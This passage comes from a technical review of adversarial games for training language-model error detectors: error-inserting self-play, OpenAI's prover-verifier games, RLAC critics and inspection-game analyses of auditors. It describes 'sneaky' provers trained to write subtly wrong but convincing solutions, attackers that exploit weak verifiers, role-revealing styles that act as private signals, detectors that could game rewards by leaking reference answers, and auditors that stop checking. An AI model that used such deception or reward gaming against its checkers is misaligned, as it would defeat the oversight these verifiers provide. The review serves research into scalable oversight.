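Although the training data included sound steps, the detector wrongly flagged 41 percent of the sound steps in PRM800K after the first round, up from 32 percent. The second round reversed this increase.

Although the game is about catching errors, most of the overall gain on PRM800K came from accepting sound steps more often. On DeltaBench, the final detector caught fewer errors than it did before self-play, and the average rose only because false alarms became much rarer.

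The evidence for an advantage from evenly matched opponents comes from the second round. After the lopsided match, accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. That is about 160 extra mistakes on the test's 3,400 steps, which is hard to attribute to chance in the test set. The balanced match improved the result by only about 30 steps. The evidence that a lopsided match hurts is therefore stronger than the evidence that a second balanced round helps.

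Chen and colleagues also used the detector to guide other models, which had to rewrite any step it rejected, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 78.0 to 83.0 percent. A small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, fell slightly with the detector, from 53.8 to 52.6 percent.

### Comparing the altered step with the original

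Juneja and colleagues break the tie in SPC's rewards by giving the inserter 0 for a caught error and −1 for no error. They also train the detector on errors from both past and current versions of the inserter, so that it can still catch the older kinds.

Their validity check needs neither a solver nor a language-model judge. The training problems come with worked solutions, so a program can compare each altered step with the original. It first tests whether the new step is a plausible variant, which means that:

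- it is between half and twice as long as the original;
- it isn't identical, but differs by at most 35 percent on a measure of edits;
- its sentence-similarity score is between 0.5 and 0.9.

The program then checks for differences in algebra or numerical values, illegal operations such as dividing by zero, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and inconsistent units or variables. It also measures how many names, numbers and operators the two steps share.

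This avoids the need to generate many completions, and the result doesn't depend on whether a solver happens to recover. But it treats the original step as the standard, so a correct step that takes a different route can count as an error. The table compares the two checks on possible third lines for the jacket problem, assuming the lines pass the tests for plausible variants.

| Third line | What the solver does next | Is the line wrong? | Solver check | Comparison check |
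|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax is 10 percent of 40 dollars, which is 4 dollars. | Always gets 34 | Yes | Error | Error |
| The same line | Sometimes corrects it and gets 33 | Yes | No error | Error |
| We first find 10 percent of 40 dollars, which is 4 dollars. | Always gets 34 | No | Error | Probably error |
| The total is 110 percent of 30 dollars, which is 33 dollars. | Always gets 33 | No | No error | Probably error |

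The last line is a valid way to finish the problem. If the comparison check certifies it as wrong and the detector accepts it, the inserter gets +1 for a correct step.

It's unclear how the program combines its tests. The published formula seems to require all of them to signal an error, but the false tax line breaks no theorem and mixes no units, so it could never meet that requirement. Requiring just one wouldn't work either, because harmless rewording also shares many names and numbers with the original. The actual rule is presumably somewhere in between.

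One of the published examples also conflicts with the stated limits, so the program should have rejected it. In the late-training error from the die-rolling problem, the altered step is so much longer than the original that the difference in length alone accounts for an edit distance of about 45 percent.

The check may also explain why the detector misses some errors. The detector accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term, and another that used Jensen's inequality on a function that isn't concave over the whole range. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their inserter was too small to write errors of this kind. Alternatively, the program may often have been unable to recognise them, since a theorem's conditions are hard to check automatically. The inserter gets −1 for an error the program doesn't recognise, so it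 would learn not to write such errors.

### What the equilibrium proof covers

Besides proving that an equilibrium exists, Juneja and colleagues claim that a suitable training method converges to a unique one. For this they change each player's objective from its average reward $U$ to

$$U' = U - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + c_H H(\pi).$$

The second term penalises the player's current behaviour $\pi$ for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$, and the third rewards variety in its outputs. Both coefficients are 0.01. Training uses optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which updates the players using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This dampens the cycles that arise when the players keep reacting to each other.

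The proof has a gap. The added terms ensure that each player has a single best response to a fixed opponent, but the game can still have several equilibria. In the two-line game where both players earn a reward for a catch, they can settle on either line. Terms this small hardly change that, so regularisation wouldn't fix a game with the wrong rewards.

The terms also preserve less variety than the theory suggests. Juneja and colleagues prove that no output's probability falls to zero at the optimum. But with coefficients of 0.01, if two outputs start out equally probable and one earns an average reward 0.2 points higher, it can become about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so the inserter could still write nearly the same error every time.

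The changes seem to help. With a 20-billion-parameter solver, the full method reached 85.2 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 80.9 percent without the variety term and 79.2 percent with an ordinary training method.

To compare their detector with others, the researchers used it to choose among up to five candidate steps while a solver worked through five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, a detector trained on labels from a search through possible solutions.

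Some of the averages behind this comparison can't be right. The average for ReST-MCTS is 9.1 points lower with a 27-billion-parameter solver than with a 120-billion-parameter one, although no single benchmark score is more than 6.2 points lower. Plain averages of the five scores give the new detector an advantage of 1.8 to 2.9 points, depending on the solver, and remove most of the evidence that its advantage grows with larger solvers.

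The detector's scores also worked well as a reward for training a solver. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with them reached 86.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 83.0 percent with ReST-MCTS and 80.0 percent with a reward only for correct final answers.

### Hide and Seek: rewards for errors that resist correction

In Zou and colleagues' game, a single 4-billion-parameter model plays both the inserter and the detector. The inserter receives a question and writes a complete solution, which counts as a valid error if its final answer differs from the reference answer. The detector sees the solution and the reference answer and writes a diagnosis. A separate model, which isn't being trained, then uses the diagnosis to correct the solution without seeing the question.

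The rewards combine a main goal $m$ with a secondary goal $s$:

$$R(m,s) = \max(m,\,0.05)\,(0.6 + 0.4s).$$

The inserter's main goal is a wrong final answer. Its secondary goal is itself a combination of the detector's failure and the failure of the correction. For the detector, the main goal is a right verdict and the secondary goal is a successful correction. Working through the formulas for outputs with the right format and length gives these rewards:

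| Outcome | Inserter | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer missed, correction fails | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Wrong answer missed, correction succeeds | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer caught, correction fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answer caught, correction succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Inserter's answer is right | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

The rewards are in the right order, and no combination gives the inserter more than 0.05 for a correct answer. But the reward for a caught error is high enough that safe errors remain attractive. An inserter that always writes obvious mistakes gets 0.61. One whose subtle attempts always fool the detector and resist correction gets more only if they produce a wrong answer at least 61 percent of the time.

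The small reward for right answers could also cause trouble early in training, when the inserter often fails to make a mistake. This reward is slightly higher when the detector raises a false alarm. If all eight solutions in a group are right, these small differences are the only training signal, and they push the inserter towards correct work that looks wrong. False alarms should be rare, however, because the detector can see the reference answer.

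More seriously, unfixable errors earn the highest reward. Suppose the inserter writes that the jacket costs 50 dollars and then reasons flawlessly. The correcting model can't see that the question gives a price of 40, so it can fix the solution only if the diagnosis provides that information. Wei and colleagues cut the reward for a bug that no attempt fixes, but Zou and colleagues make no such exception. They also train the detector on whichever of the eight solutions earned the inserter the most reward, which is likely to be one with an unfixable error.

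A detector that sees the reference answer can also easily earn full reward. It can reach a verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference, then write the reference answer into its diagnosis for the correcting model to copy. The format rules may forbid this, but the rest of the reward encourages it.

Five models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter one to GPT-4o, corrected between 66 and 70 percent of the planted errors when given the trained detector's diagnoses. With their own diagnoses, they corrected between 36 and 53 percent. Such similar results from very different models suggest that success depended mostly on the detector's diagnoses. The published results don't show whether those diagnoses helped by explaining the errors well or by giving away the answers.

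The trained inserter produced all the errors in this test, and the researchers chose the version of it whose errors were hardest to correct. The test therefore doesn't show whether the detector also got better at diagnosing mistakes that models make unintentionally, which is what SPC's benchmarks measure.

The game changed the kind of errors the inserter wrote. When Zou and colleagues trained an inserter without an opponent, 32 percent of its solutions had correct reasoning with only the final answer changed. Such solutions pass the validity check but are of little use for training a detector. When a general-purpose scoring model replaced the detector, 95 percent of solutions contained obvious mistakes or hints, partly because that model gave high scores to solutions that included an admission of their errors. In the full game, 93 percent had neither problem.

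The errors from the full game were also the hardest to correct. Correction failed 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for errors from the inserter trained with the scoring model and 27 percent for errors from the one trained alone. But a correction can fail because the error was subtle or because the correcting model lacked the information to fix it, and the reported failure rates don't separate the two.

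## Prover-verifier games: weighing a real error against a convincing one

An inserter must produce work that is wrong but looks right, and the developer must decide how much each property counts in the reward. In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI compared three ways of combining the two properties, in the first test of these rewards on large language models. The combination that followed their theory trained worse than one that violated it.

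In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers were mainly interested in the player that writes the solutions, unlike most developers of error-insertion games. When they trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions became longer and almost unreadable, although the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging less heavily optimised ones. The researchers hoped that if a much weaker model could check a solution, a person could too.

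### How the game runs

The prover and the detector (which the paper calls the verifier) are both from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the detector had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems are grade-school word problems, including 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. The prover trains on half of them and the detector on the other half.

The prompt randomly assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should solve the problem correctly. In the sneaky role, it is the inserter and should write a detailed, coherent solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. As in Zou and colleagues' game, the inserter writes a whole solution, and the validity check compares its final answer with the reference answer.

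In each round, the detector first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. The researchers then freeze it and train the prover against its scores. Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, and only the stock of solutions carries over. That stock now includes some from the latest prover, so the next detector trains on tricks that fooled the previous one.

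In one of the problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In OpenAI's examples, the inserter's first-round solution sets everything up correctly but then gives 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, the arithmetic is right, but the inserter has made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gives 75 for the father.

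### Two conditions on the reward

Let $v$ be the detector's score for a solution, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). Let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover's reward $r(v,q)$ to satisfy

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \quad \text{for all } v_1, v_2,$$

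$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \quad \text{whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing either is. Among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

This is the inserter's payment order $M > C > N$, with a sliding scale between a miss and a catch. The inserter earns $M = r(1,1)$ for a wrong solution that the detector fully accepts, $C = r(0,1)$ for one that it fully rejects, and less than either for a correct solution. The conditions don't specify how large the gaps should be.

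### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

In the theorem's game, the detector moves first. It commits to a way of scoring that takes into account the prover's best reply in both roles. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players are at the resulting equilibrium, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, exactly when the helpful prover is always right, the detector always accepts its solutions, and the detector rejects every wrong solution any prover could write.

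The order of moves matters, as Anil and colleagues had shown for their simpler game. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the right answer. If both players choose at once, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the detector ignores the prover, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

The proof also covers wrong solutions that the inserter hasn't written. Suppose the detector makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives, but would give a positive score to some other wrong solution. The inserter could then get a higher reward by writing that solution, so the players are not at an equilibrium. This step relies on rewarding the inserter more for more convincing errors.

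The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem and that the detector can reach zero error. Real language models fall short of both, and their output is partly random. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't exactly match the theory and that they can't guarantee finding an equilibrium efficiently.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee readable solutions. A solution is correct under the theorem if its final answer is right, so a detector that could solve every problem by itself would satisfy the theorem even if the helpful prover wrote only the answer. The prover is pushed to explain its answer only if the detector is too weak to solve the problem alone, but a weak detector may never reach zero error, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

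Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that Anil and colleagues' equilibrium result fails under looser restrictions on the players' strategies. The game may then have an equilibrium with an unreliable detector, or a reliable detector that is not part of an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day also point out that a prover who sends a single message, as in Kirchner and colleagues' version, can prove fewer kinds of claims than one who has to answer the detector's questions.

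### Three rewards on the same four answers

In the experiment, the detector's score is a number $V$ that can be negative, and the researchers tried three rewards based on it.

The signed reward, which the paper calls signed relative convincingness, is based on $V'$, the solution's score minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores above average earns $V'$ if it fits the role and $-V'$ if it doesn't. Every solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it fits.

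The gated reward (correctness-gated convincingness) is $V$ for a solution that fits the role and −2 for any other. Nearly all of the detector's scores are above −2. The last reward is $V$ for every solution, regardless of role.

The table shows these rewards for four invented solutions to the jacket problem, whose right answer is 33 dollars. The prover is in the sneaky role. The scores average zero, so $V'$ equals $V$.

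| Solution | Answer | Score | Signed | Gated | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 33 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −2 | **0.9** |
| Subtle error, taxing 40 dollars instead of 30 | 34 | 0.7 | **0.7** | **0.7** | 0.7 |
| Correct but rambling | 33 | −0.3 | −1 | −2 | −0.3 |
| Blatant error, a tax of 300 dollars | 330 | −1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

Only the gated reward satisfies both conditions, since it scores both wrong solutions above both correct ones and the subtle error above the blatant one.

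Convincingness alone gives the highest reward to the clear, correct solution, which an inserter isn't supposed to write. The signed reward also breaks the rule that any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't, because the blatant error gets −1 and the clear, correct solution gets −0.9. It breaks this rule in the helpful role too, where the rambling but correct solution would get −1 and the subtle error −0.7. And it gives all unconvincing errors the same reward, although the theory requires a higher reward for the more convincing ones. The signed reward's violations all come from the flat −1, which Kirchner and colleagues added to make convincingness a higher priority than fitting the role.

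The flat −1 changes what an inserter can gain from blatant errors. Under the gated reward, a blatant error earns 0.7 more than a correct solution, so an inserter that hasn't yet found subtle errors can improve by writing blatant ones. Under the signed reward, a blatant error earns no more than a correct solution, and only errors that are more convincing than average earn a positive reward.

The difference also affects attempts that fail. Suppose an attempt at the subtle error ends at a wrong answer with probability $p$, and otherwise ends at the right answer and looks just as convincing. The gated reward then averages $2.7p - 2$, which is more than the −1.3 for a blatant error only if $p$ is above 26 percent. The signed reward averages $1.4p - 0.7$, which is always more than the −1 for a blatant error. So an inserter under the signed reward should keep trying subtle errors even if it nearly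 always fails, whereas the gated reward gives an unskilled inserter a reason to choose blatant errors instead.

### The gated reward trains worse

In the main experiment, a round ended when the inserter's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the signed reward, the inserter needed more training to reach that point in later rounds, as expected if the detector was getting harder to fool.

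With the gated reward, the number of training steps fell between the first and third rounds and rose only from the fifth onward. The inserter's answers quickly became wrong but became convincing more slowly than under the signed reward. The calculation above predicts roughly this pattern for a reward that makes blatant errors worth writing.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the two roles came to write in distinct styles. Nearly all the correct solutions in the detector's training data came from the helpful prover, and nearly all the wrong ones came from the inserter. If so, the detector could separate right from wrong solutions by recognising which role wrote them, and training would do little to teach it to check the mathematics.

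The researchers took a copy of the prover every 400 training steps and trained a very small model to guess which role had written each of the copy's solutions, to test whether the roles were easy to tell apart. They scored the small model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the signed reward, its score reached nearly 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the roles remained very easy to tell apart throughout training.

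Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing a private signal. Because the rewards here are opposed, the inserter should drop any style that gives it away. It has to raise its score against the frozen detector, and under the gated reward it eventually did. But its solutions were still easy to tell from the helpful prover's. The prover probably found new styles in each round while the detector was still learning those of earlier rounds. A detector that relies on style should also be easy to fool, which would explain why later inserters didn't need more training.

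The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The small model's success shows that the roles were distinguishable, but the detector may not have used the same features. Blatant errors are easy to notice, so some of the early separation could reflect real mistakes rather than style. With the signed reward, the inserter also kept giving correct answers for longer in each successive round, so the roles may have become hard to separate partly because both were writing correct solutions.

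The comparison also gave the signed reward an advantage, because the researchers tuned how much of the detector's training data came from each earlier round for that reward, then reused the same proportions for the gated reward. They concede that better settings or more rounds might have helped the gated reward. They didn't test its solutions on people because its training had already gone worse.

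### Paying for convincingness alone

The reward that ignores roles produced a different game, in which a single prover with no assigned role tries to get the highest score it can. At first, correct solutions are the easiest way to score well, but further training leads the prover to whatever wrong solutions the detector overrates. Kirchner and colleagues call the procedure "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

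Training continued until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were correct. Correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run were then added to the detector's training data, and training started again. The errors are therefore real mistakes by the usual standard, even though nobody asked the prover to make any. Because one prover writes both kinds of solution, the detector also can't judge a solution by recognising which role produced it.

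In most cases, the prover took longer to reach this point in later rounds, so the detector became harder to exploit. Detectors with between 0.3 and 1 percent of the prover's compute improved the most. But they didn't always get better at resisting attackers trained with the signed or gated reward. People found the prover's solutions no easier to judge in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

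### Attacking detectors of different sizes

When one model plays both roles, slow progress by the inserter doesn't prove that the detector is good, because the shared weights might be limiting the inserter. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that never had to play the helpful role. They used all three rewards and tested the attackers against detectors of several sizes from five rounds of training with the signed reward.

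An attacker trained with the signed or gated reward counted as successful if at least 95 percent of its answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. One rewarded only for convincingness counted as successful if accuracy fell below 20 percent.

Attacks generally took longer against detectors from later rounds, and larger detectors were harder to exploit. After the initial round, no attacker beat a detector with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. A detector with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until round 4 to attackers trained with the signed reward or with convincingness alone.

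These results measure how hard it is to find an exploit with particular methods, and the researchers say that their attacks are far from complete. The theorem requires the detector to reject every wrong solution, and no number of failed attacks can prove that it does. Hammond and Adam-Day make a related distinction between a detector that is right on average, which is what ordinary training aims for, and one that no input can fool.

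The researchers also gave the detector equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. Its accuracy on this test improved over the rounds too. The test complements the attacks because its errors are the helpful prover's own mistakes.

The game worked much the same way for detectors with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote again and again that it would define "useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A detector this weak may be unable to follow any proof, so the score would not reward the prover for writing a good one.

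A detector as large as the prover didn't work either. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the detector didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an inserter can more easily predict the mistakes of a detector that resembles it. They can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the failure at either extreme of detector size. Chen and colleagues' detector improved against an inserter built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so equal size isn't always an obstacle.

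### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Since the point was to produce solutions that people can check, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. After dropping four contractors whose results were no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. They also left out problems for which they couldn't find both a correct and an incorrect solution.

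The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, although it now solved many more problems. Half of the solutions were wrong, so the contractors got better at catching the prover's mistakes, or at least lost less accuracy on them than they gained on correct solutions.

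The helpful prover's answers became easier to read, but their accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training on correct answers alone, according to OpenAI. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

The main study didn't include any of the inserter's solutions. The evidence that people found those from later rounds harder to judge comes from an earlier pilot, which had 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the solutions in order over about a month, starting with the earliest rounds. Practice would have made the later solutions seem easier, so the real decline in accuracy could be larger than the measured one. But fatigue could have caused the whole decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed", yet they report the decline as a finding in the abstract without mentioning the flaw.

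Some independent evidence indicates that the errors became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of the inserter's solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the later solutions were mostly sound apart from a local flaw. GPT-4 could still detect the flaw, so the errors were hard to spot for people in a hurry but not for a strong model.

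### Keeping the answer and changing the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might come from using one text both to solve the problem and to explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried separating the two. They first train a solver only for correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution in a form that a small detector can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

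Kim and Lee also ran their own version of the original game on small open models, with a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter detector. The loss of accuracy was much larger than in OpenAI's 2024 experiment. The prover got 22.3 percent of test problems right, compared with 57.0 percent for a model trained only for correctness and 56.9 percent with the separate translator. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because Kim and Lee changed the models, the detector's training objective and the scaling of the reward, and gave the inserter the right answer so that it could avoid producing it.

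Their reward keeps the flat penalty for unconvincing solutions but closes one of the gaps in the signed reward. A solution earns −2 if it doesn't fit its role or if its score is at or below the average. Of the four jacket solutions, only the subtle error earns the inserter a positive reward, and the other three earn −2. A clear, correct solution no longer earns more than a blatant error, but the two are tied, so the reward still doesn't strictly satisfy the requirement that fitting solutions always earn more.

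The faithful role needs a special rule because the solver is sometimes wrong. A faithful translation then defends a wrong answer, and rewarding the translator for being convincing would train it to mislead. Kim and Lee reverse the sign in these cases, so among translations that score above average, more convincing ones get a larger penalty. They use the reference answer to decide when the rule applies.

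They didn't test the translations on people, and one of their examples suggests that a high score may not mean much. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the first day's number is 42 and the second day's is 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126, a mistake that the original solver also made before training.

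The explanations are almost identical, so the detector can tell them apart only by doing the missing addition itself or by relying on the wording. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting "straight to the point", but it leaves out the step a reader would need to catch the error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the same concern about reasoning that is coherent from line to line but skips a part only a strong model can fill in. It also notes that some researchers define legibility as whether a person can follow the reasoning, while Kirchner and colleagues define it as how well a weak checker can reject wrong solutions. On the library problem, a detector that can add 42 and 126 would pass their test without help from the explanation.

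## What the detector is paid for: false alarms, lax checking and the need for errors to catch

The detector's rewards can encourage bad behavior even when the inserter's rewards are in the right order. A detector that isn't penalized for false alarms does best by flagging everything, and one that rarely sees an error may get a higher reward by not checking at all.

### When a flag is worth raising

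Suppose the detector gains $g$ for catching an error, loses $c$ for a false alarm, and gets nothing for letting work pass. If the chance of an error is $p$, flagging earns $pg - (1-p)c$ on average. This is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for a catch, the detector should flag anything that is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is a quarter of the reward, it should flag anything with more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If there is no penalty, it should flag everything that has any chance of being wrong.

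Many systems also reward the detector for passing sound work or penalise it for missing errors. The formula still holds if $c$ is the total reward the detector loses by flagging sound work instead of passing it, and $g$ is the total it gains by flagging wrong work instead of passing it. If a right verdict scores +1 and a wrong one −1, $c$ and $g$ are both 2, and the threshold is one half.

The right threshold doesn't guarantee useful flags, because the chance that a flagged line is wrong also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector trains on an even mix of sound and altered lines and learns to flag 80 percent of the altered ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. In training, eight of every nine flags are right. A developer then runs it on 10,000 lines of ordinary work, of which 1 percent are wrong. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong lines and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 7.5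 percent of its flags are right. A detector that passed everything would be right about 99 percent of the lines, compared with 89.9 percent for this one.

To see how far off the threshold is, let $\pi$ be the share of work that is wrong, and let $L$ be how many times more often a given clue turns up in wrong work than in sound work. Flagging is then worthwhile when

$$L > \frac{c}{g}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

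If the reward for a correct flag equals the penalty for a false alarm, the detector should flag a line when its likelihood ratio $L$ is above 1 in training, where half the lines are wrong, but only when $L$ is above 99 in ordinary work, where 1 percent are wrong. A line with a 90 percent chance of being wrong in training has $L = 9$, so in ordinary work its chance of being wrong is only about 8 percent.

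A developer can correct for this after training by having the detector report a probability and adjusting it for the real error rate. Making the penalty for a false alarm 99 times the reward for a catch would give the same rule during training, but one false alarm would cancel the reward for 99 catches, and the detector might learn to flag nothing. The even-mix threshold needs no correction if missing an error does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

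The conversion works only if planted errors look like real ones, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that the two become less alike. Both problems may have contributed to BugLab's many false warnings.

### A critic that has to name the fault

A detector that gives only a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the detector to name a specific fault. A writer model produces a biography or a program and tries to get it right. A critic then names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a birth year in the biography or an input that the program would mishandle. An external validator checks only that point. If the work fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

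A piece of work is correct only if it meets every requirement, so a critic that can find the requirement the work is most likely to fail needs to check only that one.

Under these rewards, the critic gains nothing from vague suspicion. It also can't raise its catch rate by flagging more, since it names one fault per attempt and every rejected criticism counts against it in training. The writer loses whenever the critic is right, so it has no reason to help the critic by making easy errors or sending private signals.

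However, the critic has to name something even if the work is flawless, so the flagging threshold has no effect and the critic doesn't learn when to stay silent. In the programming experiments, only about 40 percent of its test cases exposed a real error. That is good enough when a validator checks each one, but a developer who used the critic alone would get mostly false alarms.

In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gains were smaller in programming, where the average score of an instruction-tuned model rose from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that trained on eleven times as many problems and ran about 40 times as many tests reached 55.9.

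Wu and colleagues also replaced parts of the system, using a 4-billion-parameter writer:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random answers | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The random validator removed all the benefit, which is good evidence that the validity check has to be reliable. The evidence for a critic that keeps learning is weaker. With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the writer's facts were correct, though Wu and colleagues object that the writer achieved this by stating fewer facts. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed an error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39 percent. But the final scores on HumanEval,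 a standard set of programming problems, were close, at 92.1 and 93.3 percent.

### How good behaviour can weaken checking

Nobody plants errors in that game, so the critic has fewer errors to find as the writer improves. Agarwal and colleagues analyse how this affects a detector that can choose whether to check. In their model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to send an answer for checking. The solver has some incentive to give a wrong answer, for example because earlier training rewarded it for sounding confident.

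Let $T$ be the value of that temptation, $D$ what the solver loses when a check finds its answer wrong, and $u$ the share of answers that the auditor has checked. Answering correctly is better for the solver when

$$uD > T.$$

The auditor gains $g$ for a catch, loses $c$ for a false alarm, and pays $k$ for every check. If a share $e$ of the answers are wrong, a check earns it $eg - (1-e)c - k$ on average. Checking is worthwhile when

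$$e > \frac{c+k}{c+g},$$

which is the flagging threshold from before with the cost of checking added.

Suppose $T = 0.5$, $D = 2$, $g = 1$, $c = 0.2$ and $k = 0.1$. The solver then earns more from correct answers than wrong ones if the auditor checks more than 25 percent of answers, and the auditor earns more by checking if more than 25 percent of answers are wrong. If the auditor starts by checking half of the answers, the solver learns to make fewer errors. Once only 5 percent of answers are wrong, each check lowers the auditor's reward by 0.24 on average, so the auditor checks less often. When it checks less than 25 percent of answers, wrong answers again earn the solver more than correct ones, and its errors return.

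At the only fixed point, both players are indifferent, with 25 percent of answers wrong and 25 percent checked. Agarwal and colleagues point out that training won't generally settle there. It may cycle instead.

The table shows how changing one payment at a time moves this fixed point.

| Payments | Answers wrong | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 25% |
| Penalty for the solver doubled, $D = 4$ | 25% | 12.5% |
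| Reward for a catch doubled, $g = 2$ | 14% | 25% |
| No penalty for false alarms, $c = 0$ | 10% | 25% |

Doubling the solver's penalty doesn't reduce its errors, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. Only the auditor's own payoffs change the error rate. Leaving false alarms unpenalized seems attractive here because a check always reveals the truth, so a wrong flag wastes effort but doesn't get anyone wrongly penalized.

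If the check is unreliable, the auditor may never stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues show that when the judge finds fault often enough with answers that the solver meant to get right, a large reward for catches makes constant checking worthwhile. The auditor is then rewarded for the solver's honest mistakes and for correct answers that the judge wrongly faults.

### The inspection game

Economists know this problem as the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to pay for an inspection and the other party decides whether to break the rules. In 1989, the political scientist George Tsebelis described the "paradox of penalties", in which a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues say their formula for the fixed point isn't new.

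People only partly follow the theory. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to penalties more than it predicts. Language models may also depart from the theory, since they adjust gradually and can miss an error even when they check for one.

The paradox arises only if the inspector can check less when violations become rare. With the payments in the example, if the auditor always had to check 26 percent of answers, the solver would always do best by answering correctly. Agarwal and colleagues propose something similar but don't test it. A judge would review every flagged answer and a random share of the rest, and neither player would know in advance which ones. Both players could then lose reward for a miss that the review exposed, so the auditor couldn't protect itself by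 staying silent.

Another remedy is to ensure that there are always errors to catch. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. An inserter supplies these violations by planting errors. If the solver's own error rate is 5 percent and the auditor needs a rate of 25 percent to make checking worthwhile, planting errors in about 21 percent of the answers raises the rate to that level. Because the auditor then sees more errors than the solver makes on its own, its flagging threshold needs the correction described earlier.

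An inserter does this job only if its own rewards keep it supplying errors. If it gets more reward for planting nothing than for being caught, it can stop planting errors once the detector gets good, much like the solver in the inspection game.

### An auditor that stopped checking

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, two 7-billion-parameter models play the game with programming problems. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor writes either nothing or one assertion, a line of test code that should pass for a correct program and fail for the solver's. A separate set of tests determines whether the program is correct.

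Under the default payments, the auditor stayed silent 99.7 percent of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a direct example of their model, in which checking collapses once correct programs become common. But about 60 percent of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of that run, so there were still many errors to catch.

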